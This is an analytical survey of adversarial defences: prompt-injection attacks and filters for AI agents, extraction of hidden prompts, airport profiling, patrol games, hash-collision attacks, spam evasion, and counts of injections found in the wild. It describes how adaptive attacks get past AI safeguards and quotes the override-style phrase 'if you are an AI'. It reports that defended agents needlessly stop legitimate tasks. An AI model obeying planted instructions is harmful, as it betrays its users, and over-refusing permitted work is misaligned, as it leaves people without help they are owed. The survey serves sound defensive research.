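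| PIGuard (filter) | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT (limits the agent's actions) | 2.6% | 6.4% |

AutoDojo succeeded 52.4% of the time when there was no defence, so the filters helped, but much less than their results against the fixed attack suggested. Its success rate against PIGuard was 28%, compared with 71% for the attacks in Nasr and colleagues' tests, which shows that an attack success rate depends on the attacker as well as the defence.

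A fixed attack can also make a defence look better than it is because the underlying model is already resistant to the attack. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time without a defence, so even a useless defence would have scored nearly perfectly.

An attack's success also depends on how much the user's request specifies. Some requests specify everything, such as changing an address to one that the user gives. Others leave details to a document ("pay the bill in this file"), and some leave the action itself open ("do everything on my to-do list"). Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases with fully specified requests and 54.2% of cases where the action was open. If the agent is supposed to take instructions from a list, an injection can be another item on that list, and a filter that looks for instructions where they don't belong has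 little to detect. People often give agents open requests to avoid spelling everything out.

### Training on more attacks

One remedy for having too few known attacks is to generate thousands more and train the model to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more successful attack generator provides better training material by comparing two existing generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith. PISmith succeeded on more of the training tasks and supplied more examples for both models.

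He and colleagues trained each model on each set of examples, by imitation of correct behaviour or by reinforcement learning. They then attacked the results on 40 new task pairs with one fixed and two adaptive attacks. These are the success rates of whichever attack did best, with the number of training examples in brackets. The last column is for their own generator, PIPETTE-Red:

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's examples | PISmith's examples | PIPETTE-Red's examples |
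|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 27.5% (4,282) | 47.5% (7,132) | 20.0% (8,299) |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% (4,282) | 12.5% (7,132) | 2.5% (8,299) |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement | 25.0% (1,671) | 27.5% (1,783) | 10.0% (2,112) |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 15.0% (1,671) | 20.0% (1,783) | 5.0% (2,112) |

PISmith's larger sets gave weaker protection than RL-Hammer's in three of the four setups, but only the first row has a large gap. With 40 task pairs, each pair accounts for 2.5 percentage points. PIPETTE-Red supplied the most examples and gave the best protection in every row, so these results don't show that more examples do harm.

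He and colleagues attribute the difference to variety. A generator that is rewarded for each success gains little from finding new methods once it has one that works, so it can produce thousands of rewordings of the same trick. They measured how well the methods in each collection explained attacks from outside it. For RL-Hammer and PISmith, this score stopped improving early. PIPETTE-Red receives extra reward for successful attacks that its earlier methods don't explain, and its score reached 0.60 on one model and 0.77 on the other, compared with about 0.20 and 0.35 for RL-Hammer. The explanation is plausible but not certain, because the collections also differ in size and in how the generators sampled their attacks.

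The complete PIPETTE method adds a new way of training the defended model. On three models, adaptive attacks with up to 250 attempts per task pair then succeeded between 0% and 10% of the time. On GPT-OSS-20B, which had been the easiest to attack, the rate fell from 92.5% to 10%. This is much better than the trained defences did in Nasr and colleagues' tests, but the attacker was also weaker. It used a small language model with 4 billion parameters, and its instructions contained nothing specific to PIPETTE. Go programs trained against a series of attackers had also looked well protected until researchers trained new attackers that beat them.

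In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) claim less for their training method, stating that they consider only static attacks, which the attacker chooses without regard to the defended model. On AgentDojo, RAISED lowered the attack success rate against the Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0%. An older method, SecAlign++, lowered it to 1.1%. SecAlign++ comes from the same paper as MetaSecAlign, which had a similarly low rate on static attacks before Nasr and colleagues raised it to 96% with adaptive attacks. RAISED may be more robust than MetaSecAlign, but we can't tell from its 1.0% rate on static attacks.

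RAISED's main advance is in usefulness. Dhouib and colleagues found that models trained to resist injections often stop before finishing legitimate work. In one example, a user asks an agent to change a password from start to finish. The defended agent stops to ask the user for the verification code, even though it could retrieve the code with its own tools. Its training included many examples of not following directions from outside material and few of following legitimate ones.

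To avoid this, RAISED has the original model solve tasks without injections, some of which require acting on directions in a tool's output. It then trains a copy to respond the same way when the material contains an injection. In AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, the undefended Gemma model completed 61.7% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 60.0% with RAISED and 45.6% with SecAlign++.

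### A filter on the way out

Some defences check a model's output instead of its input. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secret credentials in a chatbot's hidden instructions and tried to extract them. The study comes from the University of Michigan and Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems.

Their attacking program sent ten messages a round and revised its approach according to the replies. In all, it made more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations. A reply scored 0.30 for each complete secret and less for the chatbot's name or fragments of its instructions. The configuration with no defence gave up everything within the first 25 rounds. Deep and colleagues ran the others until a reply scored at least 0.9 or 500 rounds had passed:

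| Defence | Round in which a reply reached 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Screen incoming messages | 39 |
| Tell the model never to reveal credentials | 49 |
| Put marks around the user's text | 84 |
| Give the hidden instructions a higher priority | 247 |
| Put security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Filter outgoing replies | never |
| All of these combined | never |
| All of these except the outgoing filter | never |

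Short tests would have been misleading. The highest score for the configuration with rules at both ends was 0.05 after 25 rounds, but had reached 0.95 by round 277. In every configuration that broke, the score jumped after a long period of minor leaks.

The outgoing filter is a simple program that blocks any reply containing a piece of the hidden instructions. No argument can persuade it, because it doesn't interpret the conversation. Neither configuration that included it had a single leak. (Deep and colleagues give the total for their final stress test as 15,000 attacks, but the six runs of 5,000 that they describe would make 30,000.)

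However, the filter could hardly have failed this test, because both it and the program that scores leaks look for exact matches. If a reply had encoded or reworded a secret, the filter would have let it through and the program would have counted no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest adding a check for meaning, though a language model doing that check could itself be attacked.

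They also say that every defence that relied on the model eventually broke, which is too strong. The combination without the outgoing filter leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but its highest score was 0.10, and one complete secret is worth 0.30. By their own measure, it never revealed a complete secret.

### Limiting what the agent can do

A filter on outgoing text doesn't help when the harm is a payment. For agents with tools, the equivalent is a program outside the model that decides which actions to allow. Narisetty and colleagues compare this with the history of SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of each database query before inserting the user's text, so that the database could no longer treat the text as a command, rather than by getting better at recognising malicious input. Natural language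 has no such structure to separate instructions from data, so the separation has to happen outside the model.

Progent checks each tool call against a set of rules. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and can update them during the task. CaMeL goes further. One model writes a plan from the user's request alone, and a second model, which can't use tools, reads the outside material. Even if an injection fully controls the second model, it can't add a step to the plan.

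This approach has an advantage even when the rules are simple, because an attack can be phrased in endless ways, but an agent has a limited number of tools, which its operator can list. A rule about payments works however the attack is phrased. To get past it, the attacker must reach the goal through actions that the rules permit or find a fault in the rules.

The adaptive tests so far support this. AutoDojo reports that Progent, DRIFT and ROPE (another defence that limits actions) kept attack success at or below 11% for every type of request on AgentDojo, and that CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. DRIFT, which relies partly on a language model to judge whether instructions conflict with the task, let through more than twice as many attacks under AutoDojo as under the fixed attack. Ma also led the work on ROPE, so an independent test of that defence would be more convincing.

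Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe ran a preliminary test of Progent, which has not been peer reviewed, on an agent that used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. Progent reduced a fixed attack's average success rate across three sets of tasks from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then wrote an adaptive attack on the model that writes Progent's rules, and it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is lower than the fixed attack's rate, which suggests a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They think the adaptive attack's milder wording made the agent itself less likely to obey. Neither their test nor AutoDojo involved as much effort as Nasr and colleagues put into attacking the earlier defences.

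The cost in usefulness can be high:

| Study and defence | Tasks completed without the defence | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, DRIFT on Claude Haiku 4.5, no attack | 70.2% | 45.6% |
| Narisetty and colleagues, Progent, during attacks | 45.2% | 27.1% |
| CaMeL's designers, during attacks | 84% | 77% |

In Narisetty and colleagues' test, no attack on the office tasks succeeded even without a defence, yet Progent cut the share of these tasks completed from 56.3% to 28.5% and required about 15 times as many calls to the language model. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Progent reduced the completion rate by at most 7 percentage points. One likely reason is that Narisetty and colleagues used the same small model to write the rules, and badly written rules block legitimate work.

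Filters don't necessarily let agents complete more tasks than other defences do. PIGuard and Protect AI reduced completed tasks by a quarter to a half on every model that Ma and colleagues tested, because they removed material the agent needed. Progent was safer and more useful than these filters. CaMeL was safer still, but it reduced completed tasks the most on four of the five models.

Some problems remain however good the rules are. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, an attacker who can alter the file may only need to change the account number. A rule against taking account numbers from files would stop this attack, but it would also block every legitimate payment of that kind. The agent can ask the user to confirm the payment, but people who receive many such requests tend to approve them without reading. Rules about actions also don't stop an attacker from misleading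 the user with text, such as a false summary of a document. The paper that introduced CaMeL demonstrates ways to leak information that its rules don't cover. The operator's list of dangerous actions is a representational assumption and, like any other, can be incomplete.

### Attackers with goals of their own

Defences often reduce a system's accuracy because their designers prepare for an attacker whose only goal is to make it fail. Most attackers want something more specific. *Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) proposes strategic training, in which a classifier learns to resist only opponents whose goals fall within a given set. If the set includes every possible goal, strategic training is the same as preparing for the worst case. The more goals the designer can rule out, the less accuracy the classifier loses.

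A simplified spam filter shows the possible gain. Suppose spam scores are spread evenly from 1 to 4 for honest messages and from 6 to 9 for spam, and an opponent can move any message's score by up to 2. A designer who assumes that the opponent wants as many errors as possible must allow for honest messages scoring as high as 6 and spam as low as 4. A cutoff of 5 would then misclassify a third of each, and no other cutoff would give a lower combined error rate.

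But spammers have no reason to make honest messages look like spam. If they only lower the scores of their own messages, spam still scores at least 4, and a cutoff of 4 separates it perfectly from honest messages. A designer who had chosen 5 to be safe would let a third of the spam through.

The gain from strategic training depends on being right about the attacker's goals. If a rival wants a company's customers to miss the company's honest messages, and can raise those messages' scores by 2, a cutoff of 4 blocks two thirds of them. Strategic training replaces a pessimistic assumption about the attacker with one about how the attacker will behave. That is reasonable where the attacker's motive is stable and well understood, as with spam, but risky where a single unexpected motive could do great harm. Ehrenberg and colleagues found that even limited knowledge of the attacker's incentives can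 help, though how much depends on how those incentives relate to the classifier's task.

### Planted text as a defence

A hacker's language-model agent can be manipulated through the text it reads, just like any other user's agent. It reads files and messages on the system it is attacking, and the system's owner controls what they contain. The owner can therefore plant instructions to stop or reasons for the agent to do so.

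One security vendor reports that planted text it designed stopped AI hacking agents in 152 simulated runs. Unless the attackers knew about the text and could adjust to it, this was a fixed test, and it may overstate the protection, as fixed tests of other defences did. A hacker who expects planted text can filter what their agent reads or limit what can make it stop. But planting the text takes little effort, and a hacker whose agent stops for no obvious reason must work out why before adapting.

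## Airport screening and patrol schedules

An attacker can study an AI filter by sending it text and seeing what gets through. He can study airport security in a similar way, by taking a flight with nothing to hide and noting how closely the guards search him. Such test flights became useful in the late 1990s, when US airports began using a computer to choose which passengers to search thoroughly.

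### Probing a passenger profile

The Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system, CAPS, went into use in 1999. At check-in, it compared data about the passenger with a secret profile and calculated a threat score. It flagged the passengers with the highest scores on each flight, plus a few at random. Before September 11, 2001, a flag affected only checked bags. Afterwards, it could also lead to questioning, a body search or a search of hand luggage.

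Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, a paper for a course at MIT, pointed out that the profile was secret but the flags weren't. A passenger knows whether guards have unpacked his bags. A terrorist group could therefore proceed as follows:

1. Send a member on a flight with no weapon and no plan to do harm.
2. If CAPS flags that member, try another.
3. Repeat until one member has passed several times without a flag.
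4. Send that member on the real attack.

To estimate what the group gains, Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that basic screening catches an armed terrorist 25% of the time and a thorough search catches him 75% of the time. The airport has enough staff to search 8% of passengers thoroughly. If it picks them all at random, the chance of catching him is

0.08 × 0.75 + 0.92 × 0.25 = 29%

Under CAPS, the airport searches the 6% of passengers with the highest scores and another 2% at random. If *c* is the chance that the profile flags the terrorist, the chance of catching him is

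0.02 × 0.75 + *c* × 0.75 + (0.98 − *c*) × 0.25 = 26% + *c*/2

CAPS is therefore better than random selection if *c* is above 6%. With a profile that flags half of all terrorists, screening would catch 51% of them. But if a member has passed so often that the group can be sure he won't match the profile, *c* is zero and the chance of catching him falls to 26%. That is three percentage points worse than random selection, though the paper reports four.

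On these figures, CAPS catches slightly fewer attackers than random selection if they all probe, but many more if none do. If the profile flags half of the attackers who don't probe, CAPS catches more overall as long as that group makes up at least 12% of attackers. Better basic screening would help more reliably. Raising its success rate from 25% to 40% would raise the random system's total from 29% to 43%.

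A real group can make only so many test flights, and a member who passes once may have done so only because other passengers looked more suspicious, so Chakrabarti and Strauss simulated the method. The real scores were secret, so they tried several bell-shaped distributions in which terrorists scored higher on average than other people, such as 70 against 20 out of 100. They simulated 7,000 attacks for each distribution and number of test flights, with 75 other passengers on each flight. CAPS did worse than random selection once the group required four flights without a flag, and the profile was useless once it required six. A more accurate profile made little difference.

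This argument models a deployed system and does not describe a recorded attack on it. The model assumes that the profile stays the same between the test flights and the attack, and that the group never runs out of new members to try. If the profile has an independent 80% chance of flagging each member, there is about a one in three chance that it would flag everyone in a group of five.

Chakrabarti and Strauss cite press reports that the September 11 hijackers had rehearsed on the same flights, and conclude that terrorists were already using the method. But CAPS flagged six of the 19 hijackers that day, so the plotters evidently hadn't chosen only people it would miss. They had little reason to avoid being flagged, because screeners at the time didn't look for box cutters even in a thorough search.

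### When probing puts an attacker off

A test flight can also discourage the attacker. Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, argue that critics of profiling overlook this. In their example, a lone terrorist has a 60% chance of matching the profile. He gets past basic screening 80% of the time and past a thorough search 15% of the time, and there are no random searches. He attacks only if his chance of success is at least 25%.

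Without a test flight, the attacker's chance of success is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 80% = 41%, so he attacks. If he takes a test flight first, there is a 60% chance that the system flags him, in which case he knows his chance is only 15% and gives up. Otherwise he attacks with an 80% chance of success. The overall chance of a successful attack is therefore 0.4 × 80% = 32%, so the test flight makes the airport safer.

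The result depends on how much risk the terrorist will accept:

| Lowest chance of success he accepts | Successful attack without probing | With probing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 41% | 41% |
| 15% to 41% | 41% | 32% |
| 41% to 80% | 0% | 32% |
| Above 80% | 0% | 0% |

In the third row, probing makes the airport less safe, because a cautious terrorist who would have stayed at home learns that he is unlikely to face a thorough search. A second member can also reverse Martonosi and Barnett's result. If the system flags the two independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes the test, and the chance of a successful attack rises to 51%. Martonosi and Barnett doubt that flags are independent, since intelligence services may know that the members are connected. They also say that similar examples of deterrence exist for larger groups. This is true if the profile is accurate enough.

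Martonosi and Barnett agree with Chakrabarti and Strauss about basic screening. With few random searches, the chance of stopping an attacker is about *p* + *c*·*e*, where *p* is the success rate of basic screening, *c* is the chance that the profile flags an attacker, and *e* is how much a thorough search adds to the success rate. Their rough guesses are 20% for *p*, 50% for *c* and 30% for *e*, which gives 35%. An airport could raise this to 40% by increasing *p* by 5 percentage points, *e* by 10 or *c* by 17. Deterrence could double the benefit. If the chance of being stopped that would deter a terrorist is spread evenly between 25% and 75%, the same improvement cuts the chance of a successful attack from 52% to 42%, because fewer terrorists try. Martonosi and Barnett stress that nobody knows the true values.

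### How much weight to give a profile

An airport can use a profile without trusting it completely. In 2012, *Passenger Profiling and Screening for Aviation Security* modelled attackers who change their attributes or behaviour to fool the profile. With the best settings, profiling did at least as well as no profiling on cost, on the share of attackers caught and on how often guards inspected innocent passengers. This result is compatible with the probing argument, in which the airport keeps devoting three quarters of its thorough searches to a profile that no longer works.

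Profiling can also waste effort when nobody is trying to evade it. *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) shows that screening people in proportion to their risk is no more efficient than screening them at random, because guards keep searching the same high-risk but innocent people.

Suppose that guards pick one person at a time, keep no record of whom they have cleared, and pick person *i* with probability q_i. They need 1/q_i picks on average to reach that person. If p_i is the probability that person *i* is the one criminal, the average number of picks needed to find the criminal is

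Σ p_i/q_i

Suppose one of N people is a criminal, person i has probability p_i of being that criminal, and each search independently picks person i with probability q_i. The expected number of searches needed to find the criminal is the sum of p_i/q_i over all N people. This equals N both when everyone is equally likely to be searched (q_i = 1/N) and when q_i = p_i. It is lowest when q_i is proportional to the square root of p_i, so someone nine times as likely to be the criminal should be searched three times as often.

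In this example, 100 of 1,000 people are each nine times as likely as the others to be the criminal. The second column below gives the average number of searches if the profile is right. The third gives the average if a group learns the rule and recruits only from the 900 low-risk people.

| How guards choose people | Profile is right | Criminal is always low-risk |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1,000 | 1,000 |
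| In proportion to risk | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| By the square root of risk | 800 | 1,200 |

The square-root rule saves a fifth of the searches when the profile is right but requires a fifth more when an adversary exploits it. Only random selection takes the same number of searches in both cases. In ASIS's *Traditional Profiling Ineffective, Study Says*, Press doubts that anyone can identify people who are more than about ten times as likely as average to be terrorists. Under the square-root rule, even those people would be searched only about three times as often as average, and he questions whether such a small change is worth the other consequences of profiling.

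### Committing to a random schedule

Guards who protect places instead of screening people must also decide how to divide their effort. A security game has a defender with too few guards to protect every target and an attacker who picks one target. The defender commits to a probability of guarding each target. The attacker can learn these probabilities by watching, but he can't see the day's random draw, which has to stay hidden for the same reason as in matching pennies. The defender wants the probabilities that give her the highest expected payoff after he responds, and that payoff is the Stackelberg value.

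*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on target A and 1 from a successful attack on target B, and the defender loses 1 in either case. If an attack fails, both sides get 0.

| Guard at A / at B | Attacker's average gain at A | At B | He attacks | Defender's average loss |
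|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 | A | 0.5 |
| 70% / 30% | 0.9 | 0.7 | A | 0.3 |
| 75% / 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | either | 0.25 or 0.75 |
| 80% / 20% | 0.6 | 0.8 | B | 0.8 |
| 100% / 0% | 0 | 1 | B | 1 |

The defender's best schedule is random but not uniform. She should guard A just under 75% of the time, so that the attacker still prefers A, where he usually fails. She then loses about 0.25 on average, half of what she would lose if she flipped a fair coin to decide where to guard.

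The solution relies heavily on the defender knowing the attacker's preferences. If A is really worth 2.9 to him instead of 3, he attacks B and her loss triples from about 0.25 to about 0.75. If she isn't sure, she could guard A 70% of the time. This raises her original loss by only 0.05, and he keeps attacking A as long as it is worth more than about 2.3 to him.

### Schedules in use

Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR in August 2007 to schedule police checkpoints on its six inbound roads, and later its dog patrols. Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random* (2008) reports that in the first few months the randomised patrols and checkpoints recovered three firearms and stopped three cars carrying drugs. There were no terrorist attacks, but attacks on airports are so rare that their absence is weak evidence that any schedule works. The seizures are hard to interpret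 without knowing how many the old schedule would have produced. The drivers caught also may not have been studying the checkpoints, so stopping them doesn't test the program against someone who was.

Checkpoints are also easy to see. The model assumes that an attacker must choose a road before learning where that day's randomly chosen checkpoints are, but an accomplice could drive around the airport and phone the attacker with their locations. Moving the checkpoints often would make this harder.

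Related programs later scheduled US air marshals and Coast Guard patrols. The Coast Guard's program, PROTECT, has scheduled patrols in the port of Boston since 2011. It models attackers as usually choosing good targets but not always the best one, which makes the schedule less sensitive to small errors about their preferences. The Coast Guard reports that PROTECT eliminated the patterns in its earlier patrols and sent more patrols to high-value sites. According to *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard*, the service judged the Boston deployment a success and went on to evaluate the program in New York. These results show that the schedules became less predictable, but they don't measure how much harder an attack became.

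Poaching is common enough to allow better measurements. The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) uses past patrol records to predict where poachers will set snares, then plans patrol routes. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) reports that in an eight-month test in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park, rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre in areas where PAWS predicted a high threat as in areas where it predicted a low one.

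Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, ran further tests in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They sent rangers to areas that patrols had seldom visited, without telling them the predicted risk. The table gives the number of one-kilometre squares where rangers found signs of poaching, out of those they patrolled:

| Test | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
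|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, November–December 2017 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
| Murchison Falls, January–March 2018 | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
| Srepok, December 2018–January 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |
| Srepok, February–March 2019 | 7 of 22 | 2 of 25 | none |

The Srepok results are more convincing. In the first Murchison Falls test, rangers walked about 4 kilometres in each high-risk square and 1.3 in each low-risk one, so they had more chance to find signs of poaching in the high-risk squares. Per kilometre walked, they found signs in fewer high-risk squares than low-risk squares. In the first Srepok test, rangers covered similar distances in each group and still found nothing in the low-risk squares.

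Rangers at Srepok also removed over 1,000 snares in the first month, compared with 200 or 300 in a normal month. Other causes may explain some of this increase, since the number of rangers more than doubled between 2016 and 2018. Xu and colleagues raise the same objection to an earlier test that relied on a comparison with past averages.

These tests measured how well PAWS predicts poaching, not how poachers react to PAWS. The system accounts for how much rangers patrolled each square in the previous period, because patrols may drive poachers elsewhere. But each test lasted only a few months, in places where poachers had seldom met a patrol, so the poachers had little time or reason to change their habits.

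### Attackers who act against type

A defender who learns from attackers' behaviour gives them a reason to mislead her. In the game with two targets, suppose the defender doesn't know what A is worth to the attacker. She tries various schedules and infers his preferences from which target he attacks under each. If he acts as though A and B were both worth 1 to him, she decides to guard each half the time. He then attacks A and gains 1.5 on average instead of 0.75, while her average loss doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. An attacker who really valued both targets equally would be as willing to attack A as B, so she can't tell that he is pretending.

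Gan and colleagues prove that in security games an attacker can always do best by misleading the defender into playing her maximin strategy, the one that minimises her worst-case loss. She could have computed that strategy from her own payoffs alone, so the deception wastes her effort to learn about him but leaves her no worse off than if she had never tried. The proof leaves out what both sides gain or lose during the learning period and assumes that the attacker keeps up the pretence afterwards.

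The defender can protect herself by committing in advance to a policy that specifies how she will respond to each set of preferences she might learn. Suppose that whenever the attacker seems to value both targets equally, she guards A 50% of the time and B 49%. An attacker who has those preferences attacks B. An attacker who is only pretending to have them must also attack B, and he gains only 0.51, less than the 0.75 he would get by acting honestly.

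This removes one lie but leaves others. If the attacker acts as though A were worth 2, the defender guards A two thirds of the time, and he gains 1 by attacking it. A good policy has to consider every type of attacker he might imitate. Gan and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for this when the defender can list the types. For each type, it divides her result by what she would have got if that attacker had been honest, and it makes the lowest of these ratios as high as possible. Under the resulting policy, no attacker on the list gains by lying.

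One proposed rule for defenders who can't list the attacker types relies on ties between targets. Under the schedule that is best against an honest attacker, he often has several equally good targets. The defender can steer him towards one of them by guarding it slightly less, and the rule has her choose that target at random, favouring those where an attack would hurt her least. The choice makes no difference to an honest attacker, but a pretender may have to attack a target he doesn't want. In the two-target game, this reduces the pretender's gain from 1.5 to 1, which is still more than he gets by being honest.

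In simulations on randomly generated games, ignoring such lies usually reduced the defender's utility by very little. The loss was much larger when the possible types included an attacker whose interests were exactly opposed to hers, because every other type then had a reason to imitate that attacker. The algorithm's policy recovered most of the loss, and the random rule recovered some of it.

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to a poacher whose preferences change with black-market prices. Rangers can patrol one of two areas, and they consider two types of poacher equally likely. If the rangers ignore the deception, their average payoff is 0. A small change to their response to one type lowers their payoff against that type by 0.005, but it makes honesty the better choice for the other type and raises their average payoff to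 0.2475. In Stackelberg games more generally, no efficient algorithm can always come close to the best policy unless P = NP.

Both papers consider a single attacker who alone benefits from his deception. A program like PAWS learns from the snares of many poachers, so a single poacher who avoided his favourite area would barely change its predictions, and he would share any benefit with his competitors. Such deception is a more realistic threat from an organised group responsible for most of the attacks in the data.

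## Attacks observed on software and AI agents in use

Anyone who wants to attack a common program can run their own copy and try as many inputs as they like, while a hijacker can take only a limited number of test flights. Software attackers can therefore search for a program's fixed assumptions without its owner noticing.

### Hash tables

Programs use hash tables to store items under names, such as the fields of a web form. A hash function turns each name into a bucket number, and the program puts the item in that bucket. To find the item again, the program recalculates the number and looks only in that bucket. Before adding an item, it compares the new name with those already in the bucket to check for duplicates.

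This is fast because ordinary names spread out across the buckets. Suppose a program adds 100,000 items to a table with 100,000 buckets. There are about 5 billion pairs of names, and each pair has a 1 in 100,000 chance of sharing a bucket, so the program makes about 50,000 comparisons. But if every name falls in the same bucket, the program compares each new name with every name already there. Adding n items then takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 5 billion for 100,000 items.

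Programmers knew about this worst case and mostly ignored it because it would practically never happen by chance, but an attacker who knows the hash function can make it happen. Java's hash function for text starts at zero and, for each character, multiplies the running total by 31 and adds the character's code. "Aa" and "BB" both hash to 2,112. Stringing together 17 of these pairs can produce 2^17 = 131,072 different names, all of which land in the same bucket.

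Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, tried such inputs on widely used software. One version of the programming language Perl took almost two hours to store 90,000 names chosen to collide in it. Another version with a different hash function stored the same names in under two seconds, but was just as slow as the first when given names chosen for it. They also attacked Bro, a program that watches a network for intruders, by sending it data more slowly than a dial-up modem would. After six minutes, Bro was missing up to 71% of the traffic. Because Crosby and Wallach attacked their own machines, their results show that software in use was vulnerable, but don't show whether criminals were exploiting it.

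The remedy is for the program to choose a secret random key when it starts and use it to decide which bucket each name goes in. With universal hashing, which Carter and Wegman introduced in 1979, the probability that two given names share a bucket is at most one divided by the number of buckets. Whichever 100,000 names the attacker picks, the expected number of comparisons is again at most about 50,000. Perl's developers added a random key in 2003, but many other developers didn't. In December 2011, Klink and Wälde showed that the same attack still worked on PHP, Java, Python and Microsoft's ASP.NET, and Microsoft released an emergency patch.

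Universal hashing's guarantee holds only against an oblivious adversary, who picks the names without learning anything about the key. An adaptive adversary can time the program's responses to find out which names collide. In 2012, Aumasson, Bernstein and Boßlet found names that collided under every key in some keyed functions, so keeping the key secret was useless. Aumasson and Bernstein designed a replacement, SipHash, that Python and other languages adopted. In 2025, the developers of Node.js, which runs many web servers, disclosed that a faster hash function had made version 24 vulnerable to collision attacks again.

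Java's developers added a defence that doesn't rely on a secret. Since 2014, Java has rearranged overfull buckets into search trees, so handling 100,000 colliding names takes around 2 million comparisons instead of 5 billion. An attacker can still make the names collide, but the slowdown is now too small to make the attack worthwhile.

### Spam filters

Spammers can word an advertisement in more ways than anyone can list. A common type of spam filter, naive Bayes, treats each word as separate evidence. Suppose a filter starts at even odds and blocks any message whose odds of being spam are at least 9 to 1. If "pills" is 50 times as common in spam as in honest mail, and "free" is 4 times as common, a message with both has odds of 200 to 1. If the spammer adds two words that are each five times as common in honest mail as in spam, such as "meeting" and "agenda", the odds fall to 8 to 1 and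 the filter lets the message through.

When users report the message as spam, the filter's owner retrains the filter on the new examples. The word "meeting" then counts for less as a sign of legitimate mail, so the spammer looks for other words. Each round of retraining relies on the assumption that future spam will look like the spam in the training examples.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) measured how much a spammer gains by testing a filter. Without feedback, a spammer could get half of the blocked messages past either of two types of filter by adding up to 150 words. A spammer who could send test messages and see which got through needed only 30 words.

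*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) was the first game-theoretic treatment. Dalvi and colleagues assigned the spammer a penalty for each change to a message and a reward for getting it through. They calculated which successful disguise carried the lowest total penalty against an ordinary filter, then designed a filter to account for that disguise. In the example above, the new filter would treat the message at 8 to 1 as suspicious because it is just below the cutoff. Few honest messages combine "pills" and "free" with office words, but a spammer who makes no more changes than necessary will often produce a message just below the cutoff.

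The new filter did much better than an ordinary one on collections of real email with simulated spammers. However, Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knows the other's costs and the details of the filter. A spammer who knows about the new filter can also exploit its more sophisticated assumption about him by adding a few more words than he needs.

Spammers have changed their methods over time. Pu and Webb (2006), in *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*, examined about 1.4 million spam messages from January 2003 to January 2006, using a popular filter's tests to identify the tricks in each one. Some tricks almost disappeared over the three years. Others remained common even though the filter tested for them, which may be because they still worked on people who didn't use that filter. It's unclear whether filtering made the other tricks disappear, because spammers may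 also drop a trick when mail programs stop displaying it properly.

### Text planted for AI agents

Prompt injection gives attackers a similar opportunity with AI agents, which read text from strangers and can act on it. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Google searched for typical phrases, such as "if you are an AI", then used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match and had people check the results. Most of the matches were in articles about prompt injection.

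Many of the real injections were pranks or attempts to make AI assistants promote a business. Some were meant to keep agents away, including one that lured them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number tried to steal data, and several tried to delete all the files on the user's computer, but these were crude. Google found no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

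Google reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no counts, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for differences in the size of the monthly archives.

Three other papers did publish counts. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) also searched Common Crawl. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked for hidden text in job applicants' resumes. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs.

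| Study | What they searched | What they found | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses, October 2025 | 12,075 injections of all kinds | 10 |
| Nakibly and Babo | 142.7 million GitHub posts, August 2025 to September 2026 | 2,281 hidden texts meant for AI | 16 |
| The same study | The same posts | 43 attacks | 0.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 200,000 resumes | Injections in about 1% | 10,000 |

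The rate for resumes is about a thousand times the rate for web pages, probably because applicants have an obvious motive and can guess that a program will read their resume. The rate has also risen noticeably over the past year or two.

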